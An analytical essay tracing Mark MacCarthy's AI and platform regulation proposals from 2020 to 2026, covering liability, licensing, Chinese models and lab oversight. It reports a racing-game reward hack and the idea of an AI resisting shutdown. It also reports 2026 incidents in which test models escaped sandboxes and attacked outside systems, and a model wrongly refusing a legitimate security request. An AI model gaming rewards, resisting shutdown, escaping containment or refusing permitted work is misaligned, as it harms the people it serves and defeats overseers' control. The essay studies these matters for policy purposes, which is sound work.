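Brookings published MacCarthy's *AI needs more regulation, not less* in early 2020; a Justicia article of the same title described it as recent on 13 March. MacCarthy praised the Trump administration for leaving AI to the regulators of each industry, but criticised it for telling them to see regulation mainly as a burden. He drew his counterexamples from the business he knew from his time at Visa. In 1974 Congress limited what cardholders had to pay when thieves used their cards. People came to trust the cards, and the card networks, which could no longer pass on the losses, developed an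 early commercial use of neural networks to detect fraud. A 1970 law on credit bureaus had likewise protected consumers while the industry grew rapidly.

These examples show that regulation and growth can go together, and the fraud case gives a plausible reason why regulation might help growth. They don't show how the industries would have done without the laws, and two successes can't establish a general rule. MacCarthy still wanted Congress to act early on AI in hiring, where software was already scoring videos of job applicants, who had almost no consumer protection outside Illinois.

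Both Brookings reports appeared in a programme that Microsoft helped to fund, and Brookings disclosed this in each of them.

### *Regulating Digital Industries*

By then MacCarthy was also writing about large internet companies, with articles between 2019 and 2021 on content moderation, privacy in merger reviews and stricter privacy duties for dominant firms. He combined these subjects in *Regulating Digital Industries*, published on 7 November 2023. At the launch a week later, transcribed in Brookings' *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), he said that the book's structure came from his Georgetown courses. He added that his thinking had been shaped by lobbying for Comcast on the 1996 telecommunications law and by working on the side opposing Microsoft in its antitrust case.

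The book covers social media, search, online shopping, mobile apps and advertising technology. MacCarthy argues that people need these services to take a full part in modern life, but that the services have three connected problems. Competition fails because users want to be where their friends and the sellers already are, so each market tends towards a single supplier. Companies collect far more personal data than their services need. Harmful material spreads on platforms whose decisions about what to remove are hard to understand or challenge.

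His remedies resemble recent European laws. A regulator would set competition rules in advance, such as requiring companies to let users take their data elsewhere and forbidding them to favour their own products. Companies would need a legal basis for collecting personal data, such as genuine consent. Because the First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech, he relies mainly on transparency there. Platforms would have to explain removals, hear appeals, assess the risks of harmful content and give researchers access to data.

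He wants one agency to enforce all this and have the final say, because the aims can conflict. Letting users move their data to a rival service helps competition but may harm the privacy of friends whose information goes with it. Weakening encryption would make illegal material easier to find but also make private messages easier to read. Britain divides these matters among three regulators, which had to set up a forum to coordinate.

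He also thinks a regulator is necessary even if courts break the companies up. Senator Elizabeth Warren once suggested that, with a clear rule against certain combinations of businesses, the market would discipline itself. MacCarthy, who worked for Dingell during the AT&T break-up, drew the opposite lesson from it. A federal judge supervised that break-up for 12 years, with help from the Justice Department, the FCC and state regulators, and competition still had only limited success.

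MacCarthy would accept giving the new powers to the FTC at first, since he doubted that Congress could write the rules and create an agency at the same time. He expected the work to move to a specialised body later, as telephone regulation had. Congress assigned telephone regulation to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910, and the commission did little for two decades before the FCC took over.

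The obvious danger is that the companies would come to control their regulator, which economists call capture. MacCarthy proposed these safeguards:

- The agency would be independent of the president, particularly because its work would touch on speech.
- Commissioners would serve long terms, perhaps ten years, so that they treated the job as a career.
- Former staff could not work on the same issues for industry, or perhaps on any matter before the agency.
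- Consumer groups, academics and technical experts would have a formal role in its decisions.

The employment rule would restrict moves much like MacCarthy's own from the Dingell committee to ABC. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman who spoke at the launch, still thought that agencies that oversee a single industry were more prone to capture. MacCarthy answered that a digital unit inside the FTC would run the same risk, and that if people really believed in capture, they would have abolished the Food and Drug Administration. That reply is weak, because an agency can favour an industry and still be better than no agency. An aide to Warren suggested letting the FTC, the Justice Department and the states enforce the rules too, as another protection. MacCarthy rejected this because he wanted a single decision-maker, so his design depends heavily on that one agency avoiding capture. He and Leibowitz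 both feared that the Supreme Court would end the independence of such agencies, and MacCarthy admitted that he would then have to rethink part of the structure.

Just Security's review praised the book's detail but called MacCarthy an "unlikely optimist" who might strike readers as naive. The reviewer pointed out that Republicans and Democrats both complained about social media, but many Republicans wanted platforms to leave more content up and many Democrats wanted them to take more down. At the Brookings launch, MacCarthy happily accepted the "optimist" label. He said that major reforms take more than one Congress and that regulation would come eventually. This doesn't answer the reviewer's point about partisan aims, and his prediction is hard to prove wrong because it has no date. His emphasis on transparency is a better answer, since both parties could support it without agreeing on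 what platforms should remove.

The reviewer also found it hard to follow why MacCarthy wouldn't let his regulator oversee companies that build AI models. MacCarthy had given his reasons in October 2023, in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that AI has no clear definition and that its risks vary by use, so Congress should strengthen the agencies that already oversee those uses. He backed a proposal from his Brookings colleague Alex Engler to let these agencies demand accuracy and inspect training data and models. MacCarthy's digital regulator would oversee AI only where platforms used it.

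Asked about this at the launch, MacCarthy said that AI's costs and benefits appear "almost entirely at the application level". He doubted that it made sense for an agency to declare a general-purpose model safe for everyone. He suggested that if someone had to do it, it should be a body derived from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement and standards agency. His approach works well for a biased credit model, which has an obvious regulator, but less well for a dangerous ability built into one model that thousands of businesses use, because each agency would see only the uses in its own field. In 2025 and 2026, MacCarthy wrote about testing models before release.

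## What he has argued about AI, 2025 and 2026

### When a self-driving car crashes

In *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (Brookings, August 2025), MacCarthy proposed that the manufacturer should pay when a car with no human driver causes an accident that a competent, unimpaired and attentive human driver would have avoided. He chose cars because he thought it more useful to settle AI liability for one use than for every use at once.

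The rule is for cars that do all the driving, such as Waymo's taxis. Tesla's Autopilot needs a person ready to take over. Tesla had warned drivers of this, but a Florida jury had still recently held the company partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $243 million.

MacCarthy took the rule from the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman and compared it with three others. Under ordinary product liability, which he treats as a form of negligence, the victim has to prove a flaw in the car's design or manufacture. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for any harm the car causes, however careful the company was. A "reasonable computer driver" standard would compare the car with other self-driving cars.

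Suppose a self-driving car causes one of three crashes. In the first, it injures a worker by driving into wet cement, a mistake any attentive person would avoid but every self-driving car on the market would make. In the second, it hits a pedestrian who stepped out too suddenly for a human to react, though a rival's car would have stopped. In the third, neither a human nor any other car could have stopped in time.

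| Does the manufacturer pay? | Wet cement | Sudden pedestrian | Unavoidable crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product liability | Probably not | If the victim proves a design flaw | No |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable human driver | Yes | No | No |
| Reasonable computer driver | Probably not | Yes | No |

MacCarthy would keep ordinary product liability and add the human driver rule. The injured worker would then win fairly easily, and the pedestrian could still try to prove a design flaw.

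Others thought existing law was enough. *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* (Villasenor, 2014) saw no reason to think the legal system couldn't resolve the new questions. MacCarthy agreed that victims should keep their existing claims but thought they would seldom win, because the company holds the records of how it trained and tested the car, and the victim's expert often has to show that the company missed an affordable design that would have prevented the crash. With a technology this new, there may have been no such design, and the victim would then get nothing even though the car did something no sensible driver would do.

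Strict liability would solve that problem. The law professor David Vladeck favours it for accidents nobody can explain. He argues that it compensates blameless victims, puts the cost on companies that profit from the cars, saves on litigation and makes costs predictable. MacCarthy answered that the law can't reserve strict liability for inexplicable accidents, because it takes a trial to identify them. It would have to cover every crash a self-driving car caused. Manufacturers would then pay even where a careful human driver would have done the same thing and owed nothing, and MacCarthy thought the cost would be prohibitive.

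He gave no estimate of that cost, but judging by his own statistics, it might be bearable. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and 42,795 people died on the roads, which is one death for every 75 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate and its manufacturer paid $10 million for each death, the bill would be about 13 cents a mile. Injuries and damage would add to this, but the manufacturer of a safer fleet would pay less. His fairness objection is stronger, since it's hard to see why a company should pay for a crash that would cost a human driver nothing.

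MacCarthy objected to the computer driver standard, which is attractive because people expect machines to improve on human driving. He argued that it would excuse any blunder the whole industry still makes. It would also send courts back to arguing about technical feasibility, which makes product liability cases so hard to win.

MacCarthy admitted that his own proposal gives companies little reason to make cars safer than human drivers. He would use lawsuits mainly to compensate people and rely on regulators to raise standards, for example by requiring cars to react to a pedestrian faster than a person can.

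### Extending the rule to chatbots

Later that month, MacCarthy (2025) applied the same idea to advice in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*. Reuters had just revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. MacCarthy proposed that a company be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human would be liable for giving the same advice.

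Suppose a man on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot what to take for back pain. It suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and he ends up in hospital.

If the man's doctor had consulted the chatbot and passed on its answer, MacCarthy would hold the doctor responsible, as for any other mistake. But the man asked the chatbot himself, so MacCarthy thinks the company was practising medicine without a licence, and would have been even if the answer had been correct. Licensing is therefore the most drastic part of the proposal. Taken literally, it would stop chatbots from giving anyone personal medical advice. But MacCarthy would also let companies choose between making sure the answers aren't harmful and stopping the chatbot from answering. The first option makes sense only if the law sometimes allows unlicensed advice.

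Malpractice liability depends on how good the advice was, whereas strict liability would make the company pay regardless. Under a malpractice standard, the company would be liable for the man's injury because a competent doctor would have asked what else he was taking. If the chatbot had asked and he had forgotten to mention the warfarin, the company would have a defence, because he might have misled a doctor too.

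MacCarthy argued that a company relying on a notice that its chatbot is not a doctor would be like a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers shouldn't rely on them. Manufacturers have to make products reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, and it is foreseeable that people will ask a fluent chatbot about their health and act on the answer. He also cited a study that found warnings in fewer than 1% of AI models' answers to medical questions in 2025.

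MacCarthy would give the company whatever free speech defence a human speaker would have. But that depends on which human the chatbot resembles. Patients can sue a doctor for bad advice, but readers can rarely sue a health book's author, and a friend who recommends ibuprofen is unlikely to be held liable. MacCarthy assumes the right comparison is with the doctor. His rule works better for self-driving cars, where the only obvious comparison is with a human driver. American courts were still working out how far free speech protects chatbots. In May 2025 a Florida judge let a case against Google and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, go ahead despite First Amendment concerns. Two civil liberties groups then urged the higher courts to consider users' right to receive information.

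Whether AI needs its own liability rules is also debatable. Texas was already investigating Meta and Character.AI under its law on deceptive trade practices, and MacCarthy wanted officials and victims to keep using such laws. He saw his rule as the principle these different claims share. His best precedent was a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. The case supports the principle, but it also suggests that courts can apply it without new legislation.

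In 2010, MacCarthy opposed most new liability for payment companies, which only handled money for other people's wrongdoing, whereas an AI company supplies the harmful advice itself.

### The argument that there was still time

In *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025), published a month before the liability articles, MacCarthy accepted that AI could in principle threaten human survival but argued that the danger was too distant to be a priority.

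He began with general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in every area. Many in the industry expected it by 2030, because models had improved rapidly as companies trained them with more data and computing power. MacCarthy replied that exponential growth in a finite system always ends and that this growth already seemed to be slowing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released that year, was only a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time. Newer "reasoning" models had advanced mainly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer during training. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

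He also cited the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence requires the capacity to feel. Her argument matters less to whether AI is dangerous than he implied, because a system that feels nothing can still pursue a harmful goal, as his own examples show.

Those examples concerned alignment, the unsolved technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers can give the wrong instructions even to a tool with no purposes of its own. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a racing game, and it learned to go in circles collecting points without finishing the race. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching the goal. MacCarthy therefore thought it extremely risky to build such a system before researchers had made progress on alignment.

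People usually expect superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, to come from AI systems that do AI research and so produce better versions of themselves. MacCarthy wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing such research, even at the level of an ordinary human technician. He concluded that researchers had "plenty of time" to solve alignment and should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

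Progress in AI has made that premise outdated. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the policy group IFP (2026), they argued that these companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation.

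Other parts of the article have held up better. Alignment is still unsolved, and it remains uncertain whether, or how quickly, automated research leads to superintelligence. IFP said the resulting acceleration and risks were less well understood than the progress itself. But MacCarthy's reassurance depended on timing. He had already accepted that building highly capable AI without solving alignment would be dangerous, so once the evidence on timing changed, his own reasoning favoured acting sooner. In September 2026, Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026) gathered views from across the institution on questions that included whether regulation could prevent the threat.

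### Licences and tests for AI models

In 2023 MacCarthy wanted existing agencies to regulate the uses of AI and doubted that anyone could sensibly declare a general-purpose model safe. But in July 2026 he and David Beier, a managing director at the investment firm Bay City Capital, called for every frontier model (the most capable kind) to have a federal licence.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) proposed that approved independent auditors examine each model against standards from a neutral technical body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standards would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Companies that seriously broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties. If the government did not act on an audit within a set time, the model would count as approved,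 as happens with company mergers. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through.

The two wanted federal law to override state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity but leave states their consumer protection and injury laws, so lawsuits of the kind MacCarthy had proposed for cars and chatbots could continue. They also wanted Congress to restrain the president's use of export controls, which the administration had recently used to impose what they called a "kill switch" in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

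Others shared Beier and MacCarthy's wish for a regulator. A week earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) had suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Beier and MacCarthy described the idea of leaving regulation entirely to industry as "somewhere between naïveté and hubris".

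### Should Chinese models be allowed?

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Eleven days later it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone could download and modify it. American officials discussed restricting Chinese models. MacCarthy opposed this in *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security in August 2026. He argued that the government should let any capable model into the American market if it passed safety tests.

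The case for restrictions starts with distillation, or training one model on another's output. Officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. If it had, an American company had paid for research that a Chinese competitor then used to undercut it. Anthropic also made a strategic argument. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted to prevent distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". Safety tests don't address either concern, because a model can pass them and still be stolen or help a rival country catch up.

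MacCarthy thought the allegation was weak. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have helped. MacCarthy wrote that a company with real evidence of theft should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the country. He was therefore willing to exclude a particular model after a fair hearing, but not Chinese models as a class. This is a good answer on theft, but it doesn't address the strategic argument, which would apply even if Moonshot had invented everything itself.

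He also argued that a ban would hurt American companies. Many already used Chinese models, and 179 AI companies had asked the administration not to restrict those with open weights. During one of the summer's security incidents, the company under attack tried to use an American model to analyse the intrusion. The model misclassified the request as hacking and refused it, so the company used a Chinese open model on its own computers instead.

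Under MacCarthy's plan, testers would check models for the three dangers described in his article with Beier, both before release and periodically afterwards. If they later found a flaw, the government could withdraw the model from the market. He didn't insist on a particular tester. NIST's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 had already shown that testing Chinese models was feasible.

Open models would be difficult to withdraw. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded, and users may already have removed the safeguards the testers examined. The government could still stop cloud companies and other businesses from offering the model, which would limit but not end its use.

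MacCarthy answered the objection that China might refuse to submit its models by saying that it already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a government review before offering a model to the public. This is a precedent for making developers pass a test, but the review also enforces China's controls on information, which shows that governments can use tests for political ends. MacCarthy saw a similar danger in Washington, where he thought safety could become "a smokescreen for protectionism". He suggested that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing and that the United States could invite China to help design it.

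### Regulating the laboratories

In the summer of 2026, models that companies were still developing or testing escaped their controls and attacked outside computer systems. Testing before release assumes that a model is harmless until it is released. The July licensing plan would not have covered these incidents, because it applied to whoever provided a model to the public. That October, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) addressed the gap in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*.

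They blamed the companies' procedures as well as the models. Researchers had used inadequate sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain a model during a test, and had left the models unmonitored long enough to make repeated escape attempts. Better controls existed and might have worked. But they argued that every sandbox has weaknesses, and that a sufficiently powerful model trying to escape might get out of even the best one available. Since developers can't yet guarantee that a model will behave or that a sandbox will hold, they saw avoiding dangerous experiments until controls improve as the obvious solution.

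MacCarthy and Beier doubted that companies would do this by themselves. They described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone may permanently lose its place, so they all continue. Distrust makes this worse. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared that Google would neglect safety, and developers who consider themselves responsible keep telling themselves that if they don't get there first, someone worse will.

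They proposed that policymakers oversee the creation of scientifically based protocols for AI research. Such protocols could quickly make companies use the controls they already have. The protocols would do less where no known control is good enough, unless they also forbade some experiments, which companies would resist most. A legal duty would also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because no American company would fall behind its American rivals by obeying. It would not bind developers in China, so the international cooperation that MacCarthy had suggested in August matters even more for research than for testing.

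In three years he had moved from wanting to regulate particular uses of AI to wanting to license models, and then to supervise the research that produces them. He also saw more urgency than in 2025, when he had thought there was plenty of time. His diagnosis had changed much less. In both 2025 and 2026 he described alignment as an unsolved technical problem and traced the danger to goals that developers set badly or failed to foresee.

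MacCarthy hadn't changed his mind about the debate on extinction either. After the summer's incidents, several AI researchers warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and one at Anthropic put the chance above 10% within a decade. MacCarthy and Beier called the coverage "a distracting media frenzy". They are partly right, because a government can require better sandboxes without deciding how likely extinction is. But it can't avoid the question when it decides which experiments to forbid. If the worst likely result is another hacked website, a company can compensate the victim and try again, but if the researchers are even partly right, some experiments are too dangerous to run at all.
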